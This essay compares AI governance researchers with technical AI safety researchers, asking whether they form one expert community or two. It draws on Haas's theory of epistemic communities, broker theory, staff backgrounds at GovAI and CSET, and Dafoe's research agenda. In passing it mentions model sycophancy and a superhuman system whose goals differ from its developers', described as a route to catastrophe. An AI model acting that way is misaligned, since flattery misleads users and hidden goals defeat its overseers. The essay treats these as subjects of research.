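# AI governance researchers and technical AI safety researchers: one expert community or two?

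## What is an epistemic community, and how does a broker differ from one?

Researchers in AI governance and technical AI safety both study how people can develop advanced artificial intelligence without causing great harm. Governments that want advice on this hear from both groups. The two groups often differ in training, method and audience, so it is an open question whether they form one expert community or two, or whether governance researchers mainly carry technical knowledge to governments.

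An AI governance researcher studies the laws, institutions, incentives and agreements that shape how companies and states build and use advanced AI. Many work at think tanks and university centres, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and RAND, an American policy research organisation. A typical question is whether legal duties should apply to a model once its developer has used more than a certain amount of computation to train it, and where to set this compute threshold. To answer it, a researcher has to know how well computation predicts dangerous abilities, how easily a developer could stay just under the threshold, and which agency could check.

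Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Some work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Others study the computations inside a model (interpretability) or design tests of what it can and will do (evaluation). Many work for the companies that build the models. A typical question is whether a language model's answer came from the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. One way to test this is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

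AI governance research and technical AI safety research are different jobs. Whether the people who do them belong to one expert community depends on what holds such a community together, and political scientists have a theory about that.

### Haas's four elements

The standard account comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" in some domain. Its members share four things. The campaign to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases in that issue, can illustrate each of them:

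- Values, which give members a reason to act: people now and later deserve protection from the harm that a thinner ozone layer would do.
- Causal beliefs about where the problem comes from and what would change it: chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone.
- Tests of validity, the community's own criteria for accepting or rejecting a claim: measurements of the atmosphere and models of its chemistry settle disputes about ozone loss.
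- A common policy aim, to which members apply their expertise: international controls on the chemicals.

In Haas's account, members of an epistemic community can come from any discipline or profession, but they share a belief in particular truths or forms of knowledge. A lawyer and a machine learning engineer could share such a belief, so different training alone does not put them in separate communities. Later scholars have mostly used the concept more narrowly. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the concept has looked only at groups of scientists.

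Nuclear arms control is the best-known mixed case, in which scientists and strategists worked side by side. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed its ideas. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations of one rested partly on the experts' theories and models. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, also applies Haas's term "epistemic community" to a network of scientists and strategists. Adler found that the arms control community consisted of several factions, which shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. Haas likewise expects intense internal debate. A quarrel between governance and technical researchers would therefore not be enough to show that they are two communities; it would also matter whether they disagreed about the four elements. In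 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader likens Adler's scientists and strategists to the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety.

The definition also excludes many expert groups. Members of a profession share causal beliefs but not political values. Haas counts economists as a whole as a profession, but says Keynesians, who push a concrete set of projects that follow from their views, may be an epistemic community. Interest groups and social movements share values but not an understanding of causes. Haas proposes a behavioural test to tell them apart from epistemic communities. If evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the whaling case, he contrasts cetologists, who study whales, with both the whaling industry's managers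 and the environmental lobby.

Influence alone does not make a group an epistemic community. The special issue includes studies of bank regulators and of the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, but Haas distinguishes both groups from the epistemic communities in the other case studies. Working for a company with a stake in the issue does not necessarily disqualify experts. Atmospheric scientists employed by a corporation stood by their findings on ozone even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. Their case is relevant here because many technical safety researchers work for AI developers.

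In another of Haas's cases, several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with an ecological epistemic community during efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean, though they shared only some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns. Such an alliance can make separate groups look like one community. A joint paper or open letter signed by both AI governance and technical AI safety researchers may reflect only this kind of alliance.

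Haas attributes the power of these communities to policymakers' uncertainty. A minister who does not know how a chemical affects the stratosphere, or even what her country's interests are, turns to people who claim to know, often after a crisis. They give her an interpretation of how a physical or social process works that reflects their wider outlook. They may also tell her which policies cannot work, leaving her fewer to choose from. Haas studies the influence of experts' advice rather than its correctness, and he notes that a consensus among them need not be true.

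### Brokers and the gaps between groups

Members of an epistemic community are united by shared beliefs, whereas a broker is defined by its position, as a person or body that carries knowledge between groups with little direct contact. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* (Long, Cunningham and Braithwaite, 2013) reviewed 24 empirical articles on people in such positions, in settings from Australian hospitals to Italian television production. The gap between the groups may be physical distance, a difference of discipline or culture, or one side's lack of any basis for trusting the other. Network sociologists call the missing connection a structural hole.

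*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) examines why a broker's position matters. Burt argues that opinion and behaviour are more alike within groups than between them, so people with ties to several groups know of alternatives that their colleagues have not met. His evidence came from managers at an American electronics company rather than from AI policy, but the general claim is useful here because it suggests that we can look for a group boundary by finding where opinions stop resembling each other.

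Brokerage requires a gap between two groups. If ministers already telephone interpretability researchers, a think tank that sends those ministers summaries of interpretability research fills no structural hole, however good the summaries are. A broker must also carry something across the gap, preferably in both directions. In health research, *Knowledge brokering* describes brokers who find, assess and interpret evidence for decision makers, and who also spot new questions for researchers to take up.

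Both sides also have to trust the broker. *Deconstructing knowledge brokering for commissioned rapid reviews* studied brokers who helped policy makers commission quick surveys of evidence. It found that these brokers acted as neutral intermediaries and knew both research and policy well enough to move easily between them. But this trust can fail. In *Stabilizing brokerage*, Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011) call brokerage a fragile relationship, and Long and colleagues note that someone who belongs to both groups may appear to have divided loyalties.

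The types of broker that Long and colleagues list include the representative, who belongs to one group and deals with outsiders on its behalf, and the liaison, who connects two groups and belongs to neither. Some brokers are full members of both groups. A governance researcher who explains alignment to a parliamentary committee might be any of these, and an observer in the room could not tell which.

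Relying on a broker has drawbacks, because a direct tie between two groups spreads information more efficiently than a go-between does. One of the studies in the review, of 182 work groups at an American telecommunications company, found that leaders who acted as go-betweens could become bottlenecks and lower productivity. A broker may also gain by keeping the two sides apart. To find brokers, many of these researchers map who talks to whom and compute each person's betweenness centrality, a measure of how often that person lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. This identifies people in a position to broker, but not what they pass on or whether they pass it on faithfully.

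### The honest broker

Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about science advice, uses "broker" to describe a way of behaving. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he distinguishes four roles an expert can choose. The pure scientist stays out of policy, and the science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow decision makers' choices, often to a single preferred one. The honest broker tries to clarify those choices or add to them, much as a travel website lists the available flights and leaves the traveller to pick.

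In the compute threshold example, an issue advocate argues that the legislature should adopt a particular figure. An honest broker sets out several figures, along with alternatives such as criteria based on the model's abilities or the developer's spending, and explains the burden each would impose and which developers it would miss.

Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs open advocacy. He objects to stealth advocacy, where an expert pushes a preferred policy while claiming only to report the science. In *The Honest Broker*, he warns that issue advocacy threatens to overwhelm the other roles. He also doubts that any individual can play the honest broker well on a heated issue, since everyone has biases, and he would give the job to committees with authority and good connections to policy makers. *Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as someone with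 no stake in the outcome, a standard that would be hard to meet for anyone who entered the field out of worry about AI.

An organisation can easily be a broker in the network sense without being one in Pielke's. A think tank may be the only channel between a laboratory's safety team and a ministry, which makes it a network broker, but if it uses that channel to press for one bill, it is an advocate in Pielke's terms. An epistemic community also leans towards advocacy, if only because its members share a policy aim. When they tell a minister that an option cannot work, they narrow her choices. They may be right to do so, but an honest broker in Pielke's sense would usually start by making sure she had enough options to consider.

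### Boundary organisations

Sometimes the broker is an institution. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, calls such an institution a boundary organisation. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for one. A boundary organisation provides opportunities to make and use things that both sides can employ for their own ends, such as a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority and a politician can use to measure the productivity of research. It involves people from both science and politics, along with professional mediators. It also answers separately to each side. A think tank that briefs ministers but answers only to its donors fails the last criterion, even if the ministers find it indispensable.

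The Health Effects Institute, an American body that funds and reviews research on air pollution, shows how this works. In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency did not trust the car industry's research, and the science behind the agency's own rules was highly controversial. The agency and the industry each paid about $3 million, half of the institute's budget, and an independent board appointed the committees that chose and reviewed the research. This arrangement gave the institute credibility but made its work somewhat less useful. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged the research to be of high quality but short on relevance and timeliness.

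Guston's other example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the United States Congress. It answered to both Democrats and Republicans and earned a reputation for neutrality. Since both groups were politicians, it fits the idea of a body between science and politics less neatly. Congress closed the office in 1995 despite its balance between the parties, mainly to save money.

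Guston and colleagues hypothesised that boundary organisations help usable knowledge pass between science and policy, but they set out to see whether the idea was plausible and did not formally test it. A later article, *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001), presents these organisations as one way to stabilise the boundary between science and politics, which is risky to blur because each can start to copy the other's habits without thinking.

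### Three descriptions and what each predicts

Three descriptions of AI governance researchers follow from these ideas. They may belong to the same epistemic community as technical safety researchers and do a different part of its work. They may form their own epistemic community, with its own causal beliefs or tests of validity. Or they may be brokers, whose main work is to carry knowledge between technical researchers and governments. The evidence should look different under each description.

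| | One community | Two communities | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Varied, with frequent moves between the two kinds of work | Separate, with few moves | Enough of both fields to follow technical work and policy debate |
| Opinions | About as much disagreement inside each group as between them | Clear differences between the groups on causes, evidence or remedies | Governance researchers follow technical opinion on technical points |
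| Citations | Frequent in both directions | Mostly within each group | Governance papers cite technical ones; government documents cite the governance papers |
| Policy contacts | Both groups have them and give compatible advice | Each group has its own, and the advice may conflict | Governance researchers have many, technical researchers few |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. Training is the weakest, because Haas's definition allows members from any profession. Citations can also mislead, since a governance paper may cite a technical one for a single number, or to attack it. Opinions are better evidence of whether there are one or two communities, provided that a survey asks about causes and evidence, because two people can both be alarmed about AI and disagree entirely about why. Policy contacts are the best evidence of brokerage, because the term "broker" doesn't fit if technical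 researchers talk to governments freely without help.

The descriptions answer two different questions. "One community" and "two communities" describe how governance researchers relate to technical researchers, while "brokers" describes how technical researchers reach governments. A governance researcher could therefore be a broker whether the two groups form one community, which the broker represents, or two. Brokerage is an alternative to the other two descriptions only as an account of what governance researchers mostly do. To judge whether they are mostly brokers, one has to know how much of what they tell governments came from technical researchers and how much they found out for themselves.

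## Who are AI governance researchers, and how were they trained?

AI governance is a small, young field, and most of its researchers probably trained for something else. They work for nonprofits, think tanks, university centres, AI companies and governments. These employers have different funders and readers, which affects whom they hire and what work they reward.

### How many people work in the field

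In 2022 and again in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people work on AI safety. His 2022 figures were about 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work. In 2025 he put technical safety research at about 600 and non-technical work at 489 full-time equivalents across 45 organisations, including research groups, campaigners and government offices. (Two people who each work half-time make one full-time equivalent.) If he is right, technical research doubled in three years while non-technical work grew almost fivefold. Most posts in AI governance did not exist in 2022, so many of the people who hold them must have started their careers elsewhere.

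McAleese made the count by searching the web for organisations, partly with a Google AI research tool, and estimating their staff from their websites. Where he thought only some staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the share. He estimated 40 people at GovAI, 20 at CSET and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge. His list does not include RAND or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university centre with close ties to GovAI. He counted ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none at Anthropic.

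Several readers objected that the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group, pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who study safety under another name, and many Chinese institutes. The reader also said the center had about 18 full-time equivalents, not the 10 McAleese had estimated. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. McAleese accepted the point about academics and promised to add organisations. But someone from the Leverhulme Centre thought the estimate of 25 for that centre was too high, since perhaps a quarter of its broad work on AI ethics, governance and the humanities deals with the most advanced systems.

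"Non-technical" also covers much more than governance research. The largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 full-time equivalents. Governance staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation bring the total for these government bodies to 85. Groups that McAleese classes as advocacy, such as Pause AI, account for another 79. That leaves about 325, including grant-makers and GovAI's office managers. So the number of people who do governance research for a living is probably in the low hundreds, although RAND and the uncounted academics could raise it considerably.

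Six organisations appear on both of McAleese's lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, the forecasting group Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governance and technical researchers at each of these organisations have the same employer and may work together.

### GovAI

GovAI began at Oxford about ten years ago. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, now directs strategy and governance work at Google DeepMind. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. It is a nonprofit with a British subsidiary. It moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025.

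GovAI is funded by philanthropy, and its main donors in 2025 were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, and about 60 per cent of that went on staff. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also fund technical safety research, so governance and technical researchers partly depend on the same donors. This gives both groups a reason to care about the risks that worry those donors, but it doesn't mean they do similar work.

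GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including visitors, and its research team had grown from 11 people to 17. McAleese's figure of 40 therefore matches GovAI's entire staff, including recruiters and executive assistants. In 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed 60 staff, 27 of them in research posts. More than half of the 27 were research scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions.

In 2025 GovAI produced 28 papers and reports and eight shorter pieces on a wide range of subjects. One report finds that building a data centre costs a similar amount in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Another estimates how much AI could raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. GovAI writes for governments in Britain, the EU and the United States, and for AI companies, which it also studies. It gives the companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the documents that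 set out what level of risk a company would not accept and how it would stay below that level.

### CSET and RAND

CSET opened in 2019 within Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence services' research agency. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it was the first think tank in Washington to work only on security and emerging technology. CSET announced in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) that Helen Toner, who had helped found it, would become interim executive director in September 2025. By late July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page had dropped "interim" from her title.

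Donors fund CSET too, but its donor list, which covers only gifts made in 2025, includes none of GovAI's three main donors. Only Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave over $1 million that year. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did the Hewlett Foundation and two others. Apple, the chip maker Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums. CSET says it keeps its research independent of its funders, some of which sell the products whose regulation it studies.

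Much of what CSET does would not count as AI governance research in the sense used here. One of its seven teams works on governance, while others study biotechnology, the technical workforce and China's programmes for acquiring foreign technology. Its most prominent report of 2025 examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to see which companies sell AI to the Chinese military. This may be why McAleese's estimate for CSET is 20 full-time equivalents, well under half of its staff.

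CSET's *Who We Are* describes its analysts as advisers to national security policymakers. To inform these policymakers, CSET keeps nearly 60 datasets, translates Chinese and other foreign documents into English, and publishes a newsletter. It also runs a grants programme for technical research relevant to AI and national security, so some technical researchers get money from a governance think tank.

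RAND, which dates from the 1940s, is far older than either. It does much of its research under contract for American government agencies and has its own graduate school of public policy. AI is one of many subjects it studies, and the people who work on it often have ties to GovAI. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power used for AI, works at RAND and teaches in its graduate school, and GovAI lists him as an adjunct fellow. GovAI's affiliates also include Eric Drexler of RAND Europe and Richard Danzig, who advises RAND on AI and gave money to CSET in 2025.

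When RAND does contract research, it answers a client's question, while GovAI and CSET can more easily choose their own questions because they have gifts to spend. Contract research may come closer to what the client needs, but clients will rarely pay for research on a problem they have never thought of.

### University centres

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has two directors, the political scientist Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. The initiative's page titled *Robert Trager* lists Fazl Barez as lead for technical AI governance and several doctoral students as affiliates. Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance.

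Recent arrivals at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have varied professional backgrounds. Its *Autumn Newsletter* introduces a former banker who studies how the financial system could spread or limit risks from AI, an official who worked on climate diplomacy for the American envoy John Kerry, and an adviser with over 25 years' experience of large science projects and science diplomacy. Another newcomer, Sören Mindermann, was the scientific lead of the first *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

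At Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre has a programme on the long-term governance of AI, directed by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a group that mainly does technical evaluation and uses the results to advise policymakers. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, by contrast, has close ties to the university's Philosophy Faculty, hosts visiting fellows each term and funds graduate students, including doctoral candidates in philosophy, according to its *Meet the Team* page. A student there could write a thesis on what an AI system owes its user without any contact with government or technical work on models.

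The leading governance employers have close ties to each other. Toner and Ó hÉigeartaigh sit on GovAI's board, and the philosopher Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford initiative, was also a member at the start of 2026. Dafoe is a visiting fellow at the initiative. Such ties are unsurprising in a field of a few hundred people, and GovAI's lists of directors and affiliates are bound to make GovAI look central. But those lists also include people from technical organisations. Four of GovAI's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows work at Google DeepMind, although at least two of them work on governance or ethics there.

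### What they studied

Staff profiles give some idea of how governance researchers trained. The table below covers twelve people who worked at GovAI in 2026. Seven do research or direct it, and the other five manage researchers, edit their work or run the fellowships. The table draws on GovAI's profiles of Ben Garfinkel, John Halstead, Jonas Freund, Sam Manning, Jake Steckler, Edward Foley, Michael Bennett, Will Taylor, Nicole Wong and Elias Groll. Valerie Belu's details come from the annual report, and Alan Chan's come from his homepage.

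| Field of highest degree | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, international relations or political philosophy (doctorate) | 4 | Garfinkel, Halstead, Bennett, Belu |
| Public policy, public administration or business (master's) | 4 | Steckler, Foley, Wong, Groll |
| Law (doctorate) | 1 | Freund |
| Economics (master's) | 1 | Manning |
| Computer science (doctorate) | 1 | Chan |
| Physics and chemistry (master's) | 1 | Taylor |

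Ten of the twelve took their highest degree in the social sciences, philosophy, law or policy. The sample is small and not random, so the exact proportions mean little. Counting only highest degrees also leaves out some earlier training. Garfinkel, who directs GovAI, took his first degree in physics, mathematics and philosophy before turning to international relations. Foley studied law and economics before public policy.

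We can't tell from people's degrees what they work on now. Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy, and in early 2026 he led the GovAI team that models how attackers could use AI to spread disease, commit cybercrime or damage the electrical grid. He needs to know a good deal about biology and computer security for this, and presumably learned most of it on the job or from colleagues.

Earlier careers may matter as much as degrees. Steckler flew for the US Army and worked in the Senate. Foley had worked for Uber, for New Zealand's mission to the United Nations and for the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI's *Zachary Bernstein* describes a research scholar with 20 years in American national security and intelligence, much of it on weapons of mass destruction. These people learned how government works by working in it, experience that a technical researcher straight out of a doctorate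 usually lacks.

CSET's staff page gives job titles but not degrees. In late July 2026 it listed 49 people, excluding seven non-resident fellows and affiliates. Twenty-three were analysts, fellows and subject specialists, and 12 worked on data, software or surveys, including one machine-learning engineer. The other 14 handled management, communications, translation and administration. CSET's *Julie George* lists one research fellow's training as two degrees in political science, a doctorate in international relations and postdoctoral work on international security. CSET thus has a good number of technical people, but they mostly gather and analyse data about AI, whereas technical safety researchers work on the AI models themselves.

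Apollo Research, a technical safety group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, has the opposite balance. Of the first twelve people on its undated *Team* page, six have the title "member of technical staff", three work on governance or policy and three are executives. Job titles do not show what people studied, so we cannot tell from this comparison how far the two groups' degrees differ.

Some technical safety researchers have degrees in fields other than computer science. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, graduated in psychology in 2022. After a year of study he was doing alignment research, and he later managed four teams researching interpretability and sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

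Applicants to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, provide indirect evidence on a larger scale. MATS compared the research interests of men and women among 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. MATS suggested that the applicants' disciplines might explain this. Men make up about 80 per cent of people in software engineering and physics and 60 per cent in mathematics, while women make up about 60 per cent in the humanities.

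On that explanation, interpretability draws engineers and physicists, while governance draws people from the humanities. This is plausible, but MATS offered it as a guess. Testing it would require comparing the degrees of people interested in governance with those of people interested in interpretability, because women with physics degrees might prefer governance too.

A survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30, likewise found almost nine men for every woman. Respondents were recruited through posts on two online forums, so the survey may have missed senior researchers who rarely read them. Some respondents saw the field's narrow range of backgrounds as a weakness and wanted more people from psychology, game theory, law and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominate alignment research. Governance employers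 already hire from several of the disciplines respondents named.

### How people enter the field

Few universities offer a degree in AI governance, so much of the training happens in short fellowships. GovAI's seasonal fellowship lasts three months. Fellows choose a research project, work on it under supervision, and attend seminars with people already in the field. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London, starting in January and July, and its first Washington cohort, starting in October. Garfinkel's director's note in the annual report gives the number of fellows as 74, a record, but the report's training section gives 81 and reports a 125 per cent increase on 2024.

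Applications to GovAI rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. If all of those were for the seasonal fellowship, GovAI took fewer than one applicant in 200. With this much competition, employers can treat a place on the three-month programme as a mark of quality, somewhat as they would a degree. The competition also gives GovAI, and the few other organisations that run such programmes, a large influence on who joins the field and what they first learn to care about.

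About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest go on to graduate study, temporary posts or work in other fields, and GovAI counts AI safety as one of those other fields. So at least when it tracks careers, GovAI treats AI governance and technical safety as separate occupations.

Some of the 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI. Others joined government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI does not say how many went to each, so the list doesn't show which destinations were most common.

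GovAI also supported 15 research scholars in 2025, and lent some staff to the British government and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sixteen people graduated from a part-time remote course in AI policy. GovAI planned a fellowship track for summer 2026 for people who want to work in communications, operations or fundraising, because organisations in the field were short of such staff.

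Other programmes recruit people in mid-career. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, includes a systems engineer who works on autonomous aircraft for the Marine Corps and a professor who has spent his career on public finance and administration. A fellowship can also lead to a research job. ERA's *2024 Mentors* (2024) includes Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded a charity that teaches courses on AI safety, took GovAI's winter fellowship in 2024 and then joined IAPS as a researcher.

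Although their degrees differ, governance and technical researchers often go through the same training programmes. Scher did his first alignment research at MATS, where David Abecassis, his colleague at MIRI, studied competition between the United States and China. Scher also managed his interpretability teams at SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a part-time programme. Bennett, who had lectured in philosophy for years, used SPAR to study when AI developers should have to report safety problems. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists a computer architect in its technical governance track, and people train in both fields for that kind of work.

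A political scientist and a programmer who spend three months in the same programme meet the same mentors, read some of the same papers and hear the same arguments for worrying about advanced AI. They may well leave with shared values and a shared picture of the problem, two of Haas's four elements of an epistemic community. But the programmes attract people who were already worried, so some of the agreement was there before they arrived. And plenty of governance researchers, including many at CSET and RAND, have never attended one.

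### What earns a reputation

Technical safety researchers build their reputations much as other machine-learning researchers do. They submit papers to large annual conferences, where specialists review them, and usually post a preprint online before the review is finished. Many also release their code so that sceptical colleagues can rerun the experiments. Their most important readers are people with the skills to do the same work.

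Governance researchers often write mainly for people outside their field. In its summary of 2023, CSET counted more than 300 briefings, more than 300 media interviews and quotations, eight testimonies and over 50 reports. CSET's page *Helen Toner* lists her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 and many articles in which journalists quoted her. A good interpretability researcher could spend a whole career without testifying or being quoted in the press.

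GovAI's list of its 2025 publications gives titles and authors for all 28 papers and reports but never names a journal or conference. That may be only a matter of design, but a university department would be unlikely to leave the journals out, because hiring committees look for them. GovAI's donors and readers presumably care more about whether a report answers a question they have.

Journal articles still count for some researchers. *Michael Bennett* lists articles he published in the *Journal of Politics*, the *Journal of Business Ethics* and *Episteme*, a philosophy journal, before he moved into AI governance. Doctoral students and lecturers need publications like these to get an academic post. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* mentions work in *Science* and other journals, but only after his role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and his time in the British Cabinet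 Office. Publications and policy work both help a researcher's standing, but they take different kinds of work. An article for a politics journal can take years to appear, and by then the bill that prompted it may have passed or failed.

Faster work gets less independent checking. When a researcher briefs an official in private, nobody else can check what she said. A think tank's report may be carefully reviewed, but the think tank usually picks the reviewers. Conference review in machine learning has many faults, but it puts a paper in front of people who don't work for the author's employer and may be motivated to find mistakes.

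The two sets of venues also overlap. Five of GovAI's 28 papers link to preprints, as is common in machine learning. CSET's governance researchers presented a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy at an engineering conference on AI in 2025, and other CSET staff spoke at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Research Publications*, a co-author's homepage, describes a report on topics that American and Chinese officials could discuss. The Oxford Martin initiative published the report before its authors presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Governance researchers can win the respect of computer scientists at such conferences, but FAccT also accepts work in law and social science, so a paper there does not have to meet the standards applied to an alignment experiment.

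### Two people who crossed over

Alan Chan began with technical training. He earned a degree in mathematics from the University of Alberta in 2018, a master's in computing science there in 2020, and a doctorate in computer science from the Université de Montréal in 2024. He did his doctoral work at Mila, a leading institute for machine learning, where one of his supervisors was David Krueger, an AI safety researcher. He began moving into governance before he finished the doctorate and, according to ERA, was a research scholar at GovAI during its last year.

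Chan is now a senior research fellow at GovAI and studies AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking a flight or making a phone call. In 2025 he led a paper on the shared technical systems that agents will need, such as a way to show which person an agent is acting for, so that someone can be held responsible if it breaks the law. Although his three degrees are in mathematics and computing, he also wrote a paper on his own about a question of legal interpretation, whether an article of the EU's AI Act requires labels on what agents do.

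Toby Shevlane moved in the other direction, from law and policy to an AI company. His homepage, *Toby Shevlane*, lists a law degree from Cambridge, a master's in the evaluation of social policy from Oxford, and work as a judicial assistant in the Court of Appeal in London. His Oxford doctorate was about the risks of letting AI spread, with case studies of how OpenAI released two of its early language models. He worked part-time at GovAI while writing it, then joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist, a title that many of the company's machine-learning researchers also hold. He has since left to run Mantic, a company he co-founded that uses AI to make forecasts.

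At DeepMind, though, Shevlane was on a strategy and governance team. He had moved to a technical employer but kept much the same subject, whereas Chan had changed both. It may be easier to go from technical work to governance than the reverse, since a programmer can start reading law and policy at once, while a lawyer who wants to do interpretability research must first learn to program and train models. Two careers are too few to establish this, and Scher, who has a psychology degree, learned enough in a year.

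## How do their questions and methods differ from those of technical safety research?

Technical safety researchers mostly try to predict and change how an AI system will behave, while governance researchers mostly try to do the same for the companies and states behind it. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, made roughly this distinction in a 2018 research agenda for AI governance, then a very new field.

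### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) describes the field's task as finding the global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI for good. He wrote mainly for readers who prioritize extreme risks, and mentions the effective altruism movement. He sorts the research into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance.

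Researchers who study the technical landscape ask what AI could become able to do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make safe. Much of this work is forecasting. A researcher might model progress as a function of inputs such as computing power, data, talent and money. In one of Dafoe's toy examples, progress equals the smallest of three inputs. If two inputs are at 1 and the third is at 0, progress is 0. A breakthrough that raises the third to 1 makes progress jump to 1 at once, and a government that watched only the results would have no warning.

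AI politics deals with the motives of firms, governments, publics and researchers, and with the conflicts between them. Researchers in this area ask whether surveillance and persuasion by AI could make dictatorships more durable, when a state would take control of AI research as a military asset, and what might start an international race and how the racers could get out of it. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the summary of a talk by Dafoe for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes the subject more simply as who the relevant actors are, what they want and what they can do.

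Researchers who study ideal governance ask what people would build if they could cooperate. They study which values global institutions should serve and how to assure powerful states and companies that a new arrangement would not harm their interests.

Dafoe compares AI governance to building a city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape). Developers, residents and businesses want different things and can end up hurting each other (politics). It also helps to have a master plan that most of them would be content to live with (ideal governance).

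A year later, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, Dafoe added a fourth heading, policy, meaning the translation of long-term goals into near-term actions. GovAI's feedback on companies' safety frameworks fits better there than under any of the original three. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, still starts with the technical characteristics of advanced AI and how it might develop, as Dafoe did.

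The agenda includes a chapter on technical safety, in its part on the technical landscape, but Dafoe treats technical safety as a separate field. He uses "AI safety" for questions about how people build AI, and "AI governance" for questions about the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He suggests that the two categories can be treated as mutually exclusive and that together they cover all the work needed to make AI beneficial. This division of labour presupposes a common goal. Dafoe's version of governance research, at least, began in conversation with technical safety researchers. The people he thanks for comments, conversations or related work include Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are all known for work on technical safety.

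### A model, or the people competing to build it

The agenda names four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers could use it to make a totalitarian state almost impossible to overthrow. AI could unsettle relations between great powers and lead to war, possibly nuclear war. Someone could build a superhuman system whose goals differ from ours. Or competition could gradually force everyone to give up what they value to keep pace.

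Alignment research deals directly with only one of these, the system with the wrong goals. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator asks is aligned with its user, but that doesn't help the dictator's subjects. Dafoe also distinguishes accidents from systemic risks, in which the harm comes from how several actors respond to each other. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's nuclear missiles, each side might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and be more willing to launch early in a crisis. This could happen without any malfunction or misuse, so a researcher who studied only the AI system would find no fault to correct.

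The two groups would ask different questions about the same event. In a scenario from the agenda, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. An alignment researcher would ask what goals the training would produce and whether tests could reveal bad ones in time. A governance researcher would ask whether the laboratory would tell the government, what its rivals would do if they found out, and whether any agreement could stop them from rushing. They would need to share some answers. For example, if safe training took an extra year, the governance researcher would need to know that before proposing an agreement.

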